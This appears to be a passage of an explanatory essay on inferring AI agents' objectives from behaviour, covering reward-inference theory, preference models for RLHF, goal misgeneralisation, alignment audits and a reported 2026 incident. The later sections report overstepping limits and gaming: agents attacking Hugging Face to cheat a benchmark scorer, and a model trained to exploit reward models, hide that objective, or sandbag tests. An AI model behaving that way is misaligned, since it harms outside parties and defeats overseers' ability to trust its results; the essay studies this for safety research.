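| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for everything else | It always does the worst thing it can |

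The second reward function is the empty objective from the bottle cap example. Each of the three pairs contains a description of the policy and almost nothing else. Any other pair that fits must also contain enough information to work out the policy, because running its planner on its reward function produces that policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than these three.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for programming languages in which converting one pair into another takes little extra code. If the conversions never add more than *c* bits to the shortest program, each of the three pairs is within *c* bits of the simplest pair that fits. Similarly, (−*p*, −*R*) is within *c* bits of (*p*, *R*).

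The choice of language matters because one could design a language in which the single character "0" encodes the agent's true planner and reward function, making the true pair the simplest. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but *c* is plausibly small in ordinary ones, where a program needs only a few lines to find the action with the highest reward.

Two pairs may not be equally credible even if *c* is small. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. If the minus signs took 20 bits, the observer would have a strong reason to reject the agent that minimises reward. The proofs limit the difference in length between (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*), but don't establish which is shorter.

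For people, Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the three empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argue that a reasonable pair has to specify exactly how biased someone is in every situation. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals and with the order of the questions. A reasonable pair would have to settle all of this, and the policy alone doesn't determine how.

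This evidence is about people, and the conjecture is less convincing for a simple trained agent. The shortest description of a maze agent's policy might be a route-finding program and a reward of 1 at the door. If so, the true pair would be about as simple as the three empty ones, and a preference for simplicity would no longer count against it but still wouldn't identify it.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the observer also counts running time, the planner that ignores reward still does well, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Penalising only complex reward functions favours a reward of 0 everywhere, while penalising only complex planners favours the bottle cap's objective. She could require the planner and reward function to be about equally complex, but using one empty pair in half of the states and another in the rest could meet that requirement.

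### What the observer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer can't derive these from behaviour alone. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want.

Evidence from inside the agent can help, but it also needs interpretation. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing confidently. She might want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If we could read the program that produced her choice, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But we would have to know that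 a variable labelled "probability of winning" actually represented that probability.

The most direct way to add assumptions is to specify the agent's biases. Skalse and Abate describe methods for agents that are sensitive to risk and for agents that discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them especially impatient about short delays. These methods can infer a sensible objective from behaviour that would look inconsistent or misguided under a standard model, but each covers only the biases its designer thought of.

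The observer could instead learn the planner from tasks where she knows the reward function. She can rule out the planner that minimises reward if the agent usually earns a lot of it, and the planner that ignores reward if the agent behaves differently when the reward changes. She can then use the learned planner to infer the reward in other tasks, provided the agent plans in the same way there. Shah and colleagues tested a two-step method of this kind in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical difficulties. The observer also needs to know the agent's own objective in the first set of tasks, and a trained agent's objective may not be the training reward.

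The observer could also report every objective that fits the behaviour under any decision rule she considers plausible. For example, the agent described earlier chose a corridor with a reward of 4 in both layouts over corridors with rewards of (10, 0) and (0, 10). On a scale where 0 has utility 0 and 10 has utility 1, the utility of 4 must be at least 0.5 if the agent maximises expected utility. If it uses minimax regret, any utility above 0 fits, because the chosen corridor's largest regret is then below 1 and the others' largest regret is 1. An observer who allows both rules can conclude that the agent prefers 4 to 0, but not that it is averse to risk. She still has to decide which rules to allow, because if she allows all of them, the no-free-lunch result implies that every objective fits.

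### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Most researchers assume a single decision rule and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is safe for an observer with unlimited data. Suppose the observer assumes the rule *f* while the agent follows the rule *g*. If the true reward function is *R*₂, the observer sees the policy *g*(*R*₂) and finds a reward function *R*₁ for which *f*(*R*₁) is the same policy. Skalse and Abate ask whether *R*₁ and *R*₂ always have the same best policies and, as a stricter test, whether they always rank all policies in the same order.

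Their results separate the maximum-entropy model from the version that leaves the bonus for randomness out of the action values, which they call Boltzmann-rational.

| Assumed rule | When the inferred best policies are still right | When the inferred ranking of all policies is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly optimal | Never, if the rule is wrong | Never, even if the rule is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | The agent takes the best actions most often | Only the noise parameter is wrong |
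| Maximum-entropy | No simple condition | Only the noise parameter is wrong |

The conditions for the Boltzmann-rational model also require the agent to take each action at least some of the time, though Skalse and Abate expect that most algorithms could work without this requirement.

For example, suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 0 to an agent that takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a noise parameter of 1 will infer that the best action is worth ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9, more than either of the others. She will correctly identify the best action but think the other two are equally good, so if the best one became unavailable, she might choose the one worth 0 for the agent.

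The table also shows that an observer can safely treat a regret-minimising agent as a reward maximiser if it minimises expected regret with Boltzmann noise, because its policy is then the same as a noisy reward maximiser's. But in the maze with corridors A and B, an agent that follows minimax regret takes A even when layout 1 is rare and B has the higher expected reward. If it takes A on most runs and occasionally takes B by mistake, the observer will wrongly infer that A has the higher expected reward, and more data will make her more confident.

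Even the two noisy models can lead to different conclusions. An agent with a bonus for randomness may prefer a corridor that leads to a room with many possible moves, because it can collect more of the bonus there. An observer who assumes the agent uses ordinary action values will infer that something in the room is rewarding.

### Small errors with large effects

To turn a policy into a reward function, the observer also needs a discount factor and a model of where each action leads. If either is wrong, the inferred reward function can have the wrong best policies under any of the three standard decision rules. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a reward function whose best policies are not similar to the right ones. In their 2023 paper, they had presumed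 that the best policies would be similar.

They measure the error as a distance between reward functions. To calculate it, they remove the parts of each reward function that come from potential shaping or otherwise don't affect how it ranks policies, scale what remains to the same size, and halve the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when the adjusted functions are exact opposites. They prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no model in which shaping leaves the policy unchanged can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

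For example, an agent in room L can stay there or move to room R, where it has to remain. Its true rewards are −1 for moving and 0 for everything else. Its discount factor is 0.89, but the observer believes it is 0.9. Shaping these rewards with a potential of 0 in L and 1,000 in R gives the observer another candidate reward function.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in L for a step | 0 | 0 |
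| Moving to R | −1 | 899 |
| Each step in R | 0 | −100 |
| Total from moving, discount factor 0.9 | −1 | −1 |
| Total from moving, discount factor 0.89 | −1 | about 90 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the two reward functions predict the same behaviour, so the observer can't reject the shaped one. But at the agent's actual discount factor, the shaped reward makes moving much better than staying. If the observer uses the shaped reward to decide what is best for the agent, she will send the agent to R, although it would rather stay in L.

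A wrong model of the dynamics can have a similar effect if the reward depends on what happens after an action. Suppose the observer believes a door jams 1% of the time. She can't distinguish a reward of 0 whatever happens from a reward of 100 when the door opens and −9,900 when it jams, because under her belief both average 0. If the door actually jams 2% of the time, the second reward averages −100. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues found that mistakes about which options the agent has can also be catastrophic.

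Small errors in the observed policy can matter too. With a noise parameter of 1, a Boltzmann agent that values action 1 at 0.001 more than action 2 takes it 50.025% of the time, and an agent with the opposite preference takes it 49.975% of the time. An observer would need over ten million choices to tell them apart reliably. Skalse and Abate prove that such confusions are possible under any continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. This is partly because their distance between rewards counts a weak preference as much as a strong one. Confusing these two agents hardly matters to someone who only wants to avoid serious mistakes.

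All these theorems concern worst-case guarantees. In the two-room example, the observer goes wrong only if she chooses an extreme candidate. If the potential in R were 10 instead of 1,000, the shaped reward would still favour staying in L at a discount factor of 0.89. She could therefore avoid the error by ruling out reward functions with large rewards that nearly cancel, but only if she knows that the true one isn't of that kind. Skalse and Abate note that restrictions on the reward function can remove some of the negative results. They also report an empirical study by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward but that a more accurate model reduces them. Improving the assumed rule is therefore still worthwhile in practice, even though small errors in it can sometimes have large effects.

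### Reward and regret in people's preferences

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares a reward-based rule with a regret-based one. Its data are people's preferences between two short records of an agent's behaviour, called trajectory segments. Engineers use such preferences to train agents in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The people are judging behaviour instead of acting, but the inference has the same structure. An algorithm infers the reward function from their answers, using an assumed rule for how the reward function produces those answers.

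The usual rule scores a segment by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards the agent receives during it. Knox and colleagues propose scoring it by its regret instead:

regret(σ) = Σ (*V*(*s*ₜ) − *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ))

Here σ is the segment, and the sum runs over its steps. *V* and *Q* are the optimal values, so each term is the reward the agent can expect to lose by taking action *a*ₜ instead of the best one. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the sum simplifies to

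regret(σ) = *V*(start) − (partial return + *V*(end))

Under either rule, the person prefers segment 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(*g*₂ − *g*₁)), where *g* is a segment's partial return or its negative regret, depending on the rule. This is a Boltzmann policy for a choice between two segments.

Suppose every step in a maze gives a reward of −1, and a person compares two segments that both start five steps from the door. In the first, the agent takes two steps towards the door, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so under the usual rule the person is equally likely to prefer either. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first segment and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so under the regret rule the person prefers the first 98% of the time.

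When each action has only one possible outcome, the rules agree if both segments start in the same state and continue to the end of the task, because the starting values are then equal and the final values are 0. The rules can also disagree when the outcome depends on luck. Buying a lottery ticket that wins gives a high partial return, but it may still have been a bad decision, with positive regret.

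### What the identifiability theorem guarantees

Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on regret identify which policies are optimal. They assume that every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often, that the person's preferences follow the regret rule, and that the algorithm considers every reward function and discount factor. Any best-fitting reward function then has the same optimal policies as the true one. Because regret is never below 0, and is 0 exactly when every action in the segment is optimal, the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof holds whether or not the preferences are noisy, as long as the person is more likely to prefer the segment with less regret.

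Preferences based on partial return don't always identify the optimal policies. Suppose a safe action always gives a return of 0, and a risky one gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. A person who always prefers the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss third. The ranking would be the same if the win were 9, but the optimal action would then be the safe one instead of the risky one. Noisy answers would solve this problem, because how often the person preferred the win would show how much better it is.

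Noise doesn't help when the length of the task varies. Adding 2 to the reward for every step never changes a comparison between two segments of equal length. But if it changes the reward per step from -1 to 1, the agent does best by never reaching the door. If each segment has only one step, comparisons based on partial return contain no information about the discount factor.

The theorem guarantees the right optimal policies only in the environment where the person judged the segments. Potential shaping subtracts the same amount from *V* and *Q*, so it doesn't change any segment's regret. In the task with the locked door, the original and shaped rewards therefore produce the same regret-based preferences, although they lead to different behaviour once the door is locked. Preferences based on partial return can distinguish the two rewards. Under the original reward, a step in room R brings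 1 and the door 0, so the person prefers the step. Under the shaped reward, the step brings 0.5 and the door 4.5, so the person prefers the door. Which rule is more informative depends on whether the observer wants to know what to do in the current environment or in a changed one.

The theorem is also not evidence that people follow the regret rule. Suppose a person answers by partial return in the maze where every step has a reward of -1. Far from the door, this person is indifferent between walking towards it and walking away. An algorithm that assumes the regret rule will wrongly infer that both directions are equally good. The better guarantee is a reason to want people to answer by regret, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

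### Testing the two rules on people

Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the game. Each move cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface, and the van could also collect coins or run into roadblocks. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

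Each rule's score was the average negative log probability it gave to answers it had not been fitted to, so lower is better. Random guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These scores mean that the participants' actual answers were given a typical probability of roughly 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret did better than partial return, but neither rule predicted individual answers well.

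A second analysis supports the claim that people look beyond the rewards in a segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it started. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both of the groups large enough to test.

The researchers then used the answers to learn reward functions, and checked how well an agent that maximised them would play the game. With training sets of about 180 answers or more, both rules always led to near-optimal play. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret rule did so more often than the partial-return rule. The partial-return results include extra data that the researchers collected to help that rule. Without these data, it led to worse play than moving at random.

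They also generated artificial preferences in 100 versions of the game, and the regret rule again led to near-optimal play more often, whatever the amount of data. When learning with each rule, they used preferences generated by that same rule, so the test shows how useful each rule is when it is correct, but not what happens when the observer assumes the wrong one.

In the earlier experiment with people, the outcome of a move never depended on chance, so a person who judged each segment by how much it improved the van's prospects would have given the same answers as one who judged the quality of the agent's decisions. These rules differ when outcomes do depend on chance, so Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues treat them as separate in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The experiment is good evidence that people consider where a segment leads, but it can't show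 that they compare the agent's decisions with the best possible ones.

### Changing the answers to fit the rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the rule that the algorithm assumes, instead of looking for a more accurate rule. They taught everyone the same rewards, so any change in the answers would come from how people used those rewards.

In one experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. The first two groups' answers fitted their corresponding rules significantly better than the control group's did. The reward functions learned from their answers also led to near-optimal play more often, except with the largest training set for partial return, where the results were equal. This method isn't practical for inferring an unknown objective, because you need to know the reward function to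 calculate what to display.

They then trained people to work out one of the two quantities themselves, with ten people in each group. Again, both groups' answers moved significantly towards the rule they had learned. Training in regret also led to better reward functions, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones. So answers that fit the assumed rule more closely don't guarantee a better estimate of the objective.

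When people trained on the delivery game then judged a different game, about a spaceship, only the training in partial return had a significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. Training in regret also had less room to improve the fit, because the untrained group's answers already fitted the regret rule better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted the partial-return rule. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some rules in some settings.

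When language models are trained from human feedback, people usually compare single responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between the rules largely disappears here, and that the main training method can be derived from either rule. The choice of rule would matter more if people compared long sequences of actions.

These experiments suggest that a person's decision rule can change while the objective stays the same. An observer may therefore be able to get the person to follow an assumed rule, instead of trying to find the rule the person already follows. This is harder with a trained agent, because further training that changes its decision rule might also change its objective.

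## What do trained agents show outside the situations in which they were observed?

In the maze where every door is red, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave alike until someone changes the colours. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy instead of the goal its designer intended. A proxy is a goal that leads to much the same behaviour in training as the intended one.

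In a 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. They found that placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of the training levels prevented this.

### Two ways of training the same agent

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ask in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* what happens when such levels are rarer, and whether a different training criterion would help. In their main example, a mouse must find the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner.

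A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return by more than some amount *C*. The return is the agent's total discounted reward under the intended goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Standard training aims for the policy with the highest expected return over the training levels. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theory allows it to stop at any policy within a tolerance ε of the best. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others. Its average return is then at most 0.01 below the best, so with an ε of 0.02, training may stop there. If the cheese is never in the corner after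 deployment, and missing it lowers the return by more than 0.9, the same mouse's average return will be more than 0.9 below the best.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in general that whenever the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, training could accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. If a share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing, this policy's return is more than β*C* below the best return. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to accept such a policy.

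The alternative is to apply the minimax-regret rule to whole policies, choosing the one whose largest expected regret is smallest. A policy's largest expected regret is what it would incur if an adversary chose the levels where it does worst compared with the best possible policy. Against the mouse that runs to the corner, the adversary would always put the cheese somewhere else, and the mouse's regret would be above 0.9.

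The second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best return for the intended goal, whatever mix of levels it meets in deployment. This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can have a regret of 0 in every level. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in every mixture of levels.

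Maximising expected return would also work if training always found the exact optimum and every distinguishing level came up occasionally, because failing in any of these levels would lower the average return. Minimax regret is safer because a large loss in a rare level hardly affects the average return but counts fully towards the maximum regret.

Both results assume that the trainer can put the agent in distinguishing levels and reward it correctly there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in such unusual cases. If so, minimising regret would reinforce the error.

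### What happened in the mazes

They tested the two criteria in three kinds of randomly generated maze. In the third kind, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that kept collecting keys wasted time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested each agent only on distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly how large the share had to be before agents trained on expected return pursued the intended goal.

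| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

With smaller shares, these agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy. They had therefore learned to pursue the proxy competently instead of the intended objective.

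Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two practical substitutes for the adversary in regret-based training. The first, robust prioritised level replay, draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept. In the main tests, these changes never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

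The trainer also has to estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible return in each level. One estimate substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the best possible return exactly, which was possible only because the mazes are simple.

In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share that expected-return training needed. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The weaker methods failed when the share became too small. With no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to select, and ACCEL could succeed only if its changes to levels could create them.

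In one case, the maze with keys and chests, regret-based training (ACCEL with estimated regret) was less robust than expected-return training. When there are only three chests, the mouse seldom gets a high return by luck. Its best past return is therefore low, which makes its estimated regret low, so the adversary does not select the levels it should. The theorem assumes that the adversary can measure regret, and measuring it may be the hardest part in more complex tasks.

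### Whose regret is it?

In these experiments, the trainer uses regret to choose which levels the agent practises in. Within those levels, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward. The results are therefore not evidence that the trained mouse calculates regret or tries to minimise it.

The agent's behaviour also couldn't show whether it was maximising reward or minimising regret, because a policy that is optimal in every level does both. The phrase "trained by minimax regret" describes only how engineers chose the agent's practice levels.

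Rare levels are as much a problem for an observer as for a trainer. If only one level in 10,000 places the cheese away from the corner, an observer who watches 1,000 random runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing one. She would do better to look for levels where her candidate objectives would lead to different routes. The adversary can find such levels without a list of proxies, because the trainer knows the intended goal and can measure how far the agent falls short of it. An observer who doesn't know the goal can test only the candidates she has thought of.

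### Predicting an agent whose utility is known

Even if the observer knows the agent's utility and knows that the agent maximises expected utility, she may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because she doesn't know what it believes about that environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much she can predict.

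In Bellot and colleagues' framework, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its *world model*, a set of causal mechanisms. The observer sees the agent's circumstances, its actions, their results and the utility. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each action in the training environment are correct. Many world models meet this condition, so the observer can rule out an action in a new environment only if some other action is better under every one of them.

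Their worked example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, called X and Y here, for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels. The table shows how many patients recover in the training environment.

| | Patients at level 1 (40%) | Patients at level 2 (60%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment X | One half | One third | 40% |
| Treatment Y | All | One third | 60% |

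The system prescribes Y. A clinic wants to use the system for patients who also take another drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. In the training data, Y did better for patients who were at level 1 to begin with, but the data contain nothing about how either treatment would work at level 1 for the 60% who were at level 2. The two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as fitness, so Y may not be the better choice for both.

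In the worst case for Y, it fails for all of that 60% and X succeeds for all of them, so Y cures 40% of patients and X cures 80%, a gap of −0.4. In the best case for Y, it cures everyone and X cures only 20%, a gap of 0.8. A grounded system could believe the gap is either of these values or anything in between, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

She could rule one out if level 1 had been more common in training. Suppose 80% of patients had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates there. Even in the worst case, Y would cure 80% of patients and X 60%, so the system would certainly prescribe Y. Bellot and colleagues prove that such limits are exact for this kind of change, in which someone fixes a variable at a known value. Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range further, as it did for rewards.

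Their bounds assume a utility maximiser, but the example also shows where the decision rule would matter. Bellot and colleagues use two world models that both fit the training data to show that the system's choice is undetermined. Under the first, Y cures 80% of patients and X cures 20%. Under the second, Y cures 40% and X cures 80%. Suppose the system is unsure which model is right. If it uses minimax regret, it prescribes Y, because Y's largest regret is 0.4 and X's is 0.6. A utility maximiser prescribes X if it considers the first model less than 40% likely. In the training environment, where the recovery rates are known, both systems would prescribe Y.

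But if one treatment is better under every model that fits the data, both kinds of system reject the other treatment. The observer therefore needs to tell the two rules apart only when the bounds don't determine which treatment is better.

### What behaviour cannot show, even then

Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't answer some questions from behavioural data. If the agent learns that something about its environment has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much data she has. Knowing some consequences of the change helps a little. If she and the agent know that 90% of the new patients are at level 1, but not why, the gap between Y and X could still be as low as about −0.55.

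On one definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have had the same expected utility had that person belonged to a different group, for example another sex. Under this definition, an observer can never establish from behaviour that an agent means to be unfair, or that it regards its decisions as even close to fair. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, and for any behaviour, some world model that fits the data makes the agent's decisions fair in its own view, while others make them far from fair. Behaviour does put limits on what the agent may believe about harm.

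These results weaken when the assumptions are relaxed. If the system's beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the worst-case gap between Y and X falls from −0.4 to −0.55.

Goal misgeneralisation has a similar effect. Suppose the system has come to pursue its own idea of health instead of the biomarker that doctors recorded. If its idea agrees with the biomarker in at least 90% of the cases where the biomarker indicates health, the worst-case gap is −0.64. If the observer assumes no minimum level of agreement, the worst-case gap is −1, the lowest possible value, and she can predict nothing. She can't work out how often the two agree from the records, because nobody recorded the system's own idea of health.

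These are all worst-case bounds. Many of the world models that fit the data are far-fetched, and a real system might be easier to predict than the bounds suggest. But to exclude the far-fetched models, the observer must either make assumptions about them or use evidence other than behaviour.

### Looking inside

Some of that evidence could come from inside the agent. Bellot and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that language models contain world models, including Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's report that these models represent space and time. Such findings are better evidence of what an agent believes than of its objective, because a mouse that always runs to the corner might still represent where the cheese is. Under Abel and Ho's definition, a goal has to control behaviour, so an engineer who found a representation of the corner would have to alter it and check whether the mouse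 took a different route.

A more direct test is to plant an objective in a model and see whether people who don't know about it can find it. Anthropic calls the search for hidden objectives beneath a model's apparent behaviour an alignment audit. In 2025, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want this. A reward model is the program that scores a language model's answers during training from human feedback.

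In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers first taught a model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that training had never rewarded. If it had learned only a list of habits, it would have shown just the ones it was trained on. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective.

Four teams then audited the model without knowing its objective. Between them, they could use behavioural tests, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Three teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without those data failed. The result is therefore good evidence that auditors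 benefit from access to more than behaviour, but it doesn't show how much access to a model's internals helps.

Later results are mixed. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that in another auditing game, run by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests. *AuditBench* itself compares auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The most effective tools generate a wide variety of prompts, which is still a way of collecting behaviour. Success also depended on how the developers had trained the behaviour into the model.

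In both the mazes and the audits, a deliberate search for revealing situations is much more useful than a large sample of ordinary ones. But audits of planted objectives may be a poor guide to objectives that arise by accident, because the auditors had a fairly specific objective or behaviour to find, and somebody knew the right answer. None of these audits tested whether people can tell a model that maximises reward from one that minimises regret.

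### Is the objective in the agent or in the description?

Some philosophers would say that this search for a hidden fact is misguided. Daniel Dennett argued that we attribute beliefs and goals to a system because doing so helps us predict it. Bellot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The description is useful whether or not anything in the bear's head corresponds to it. They likewise treat their world models as representations that track an agent's behaviour, and make no claim about how the agent works.

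On this view, an agent's goal-directedness depends partly on which model of the agent an observer finds useful. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, there is nothing more to discover about which is correct. An agent that minimises expected regret and one that maximises expected reward would then be the same agent described in two ways. The audit gives this position some support, because the researchers checked how the model behaved in new situations to confirm that they had planted an objective.

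However, the view doesn't help with goal misgeneralisation. "It wants the cheese" and "it wants the corner" predict the same behaviour in most training levels but different behaviour in deployment, so at most one of them is a good description, even by Dennett's standard. An observer who cares only about prediction still has to choose between them before the cheese is placed elsewhere. Examining the agent's internals may help her predict what it will do.

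### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what motivated them, among other things. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records.

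METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score by cheating. Stealing task solutions seems to have been a less important aim. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and many were already confident of this, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution.

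Besides the agents' behaviour, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model produces as it reasons. They used AI agents to label the apparent motives of 100 of the attackers, all of whom had joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several labels.

| Apparent motive | Attackers, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
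| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two labels, so METR's conclusion depends on which motive was the main one. The labelling agents judged that the main motive was the scorer for about 60 attackers, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR warns that the two were often hard to separate, because an agent might want a record of another agent's attempt to learn about the scoring. Both motives would lead an agent to look for the same files, so its behaviour was weak evidence of which one it had.

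The transcripts are more useful for explaining behaviour that seems to make no sense. The agents had found a way to produce answers that would have passed, yet they kept working because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had reached their answers and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check. In Bellot and colleagues' terms, the agents weren't grounded. An observer who knew how the scoring worked and assumed that the agents were grounded would have inferred the wrong objective, perhaps that they wanted something other than a passing score.

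Whether the agents wanted to help others is harder to assess. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the other agents information. Their motive may have been altruistic, but some of them thought they had already lost their own chance of success. One reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent in that position would have little of its own score left to lose, so even a slight preference for helping, or a habit of following requests, could explain its choice. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents.

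METR acknowledges that its account is uncertain. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so its staff had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. These agents made mistakes that the staff sometimes took a while to notice, and the staff didn't have time to check the motive labels carefully. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and when analysing the transcripts, the model often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. METR saw no specific case of it lying but couldn't rule this out.

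Many attackers also had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped only to find something interesting. Even an accurate label may suggest a more definite aim than these agents had. The investigation didn't cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. METR's account therefore explains what these agents did in July, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting what they would do on a task that was possible to complete.
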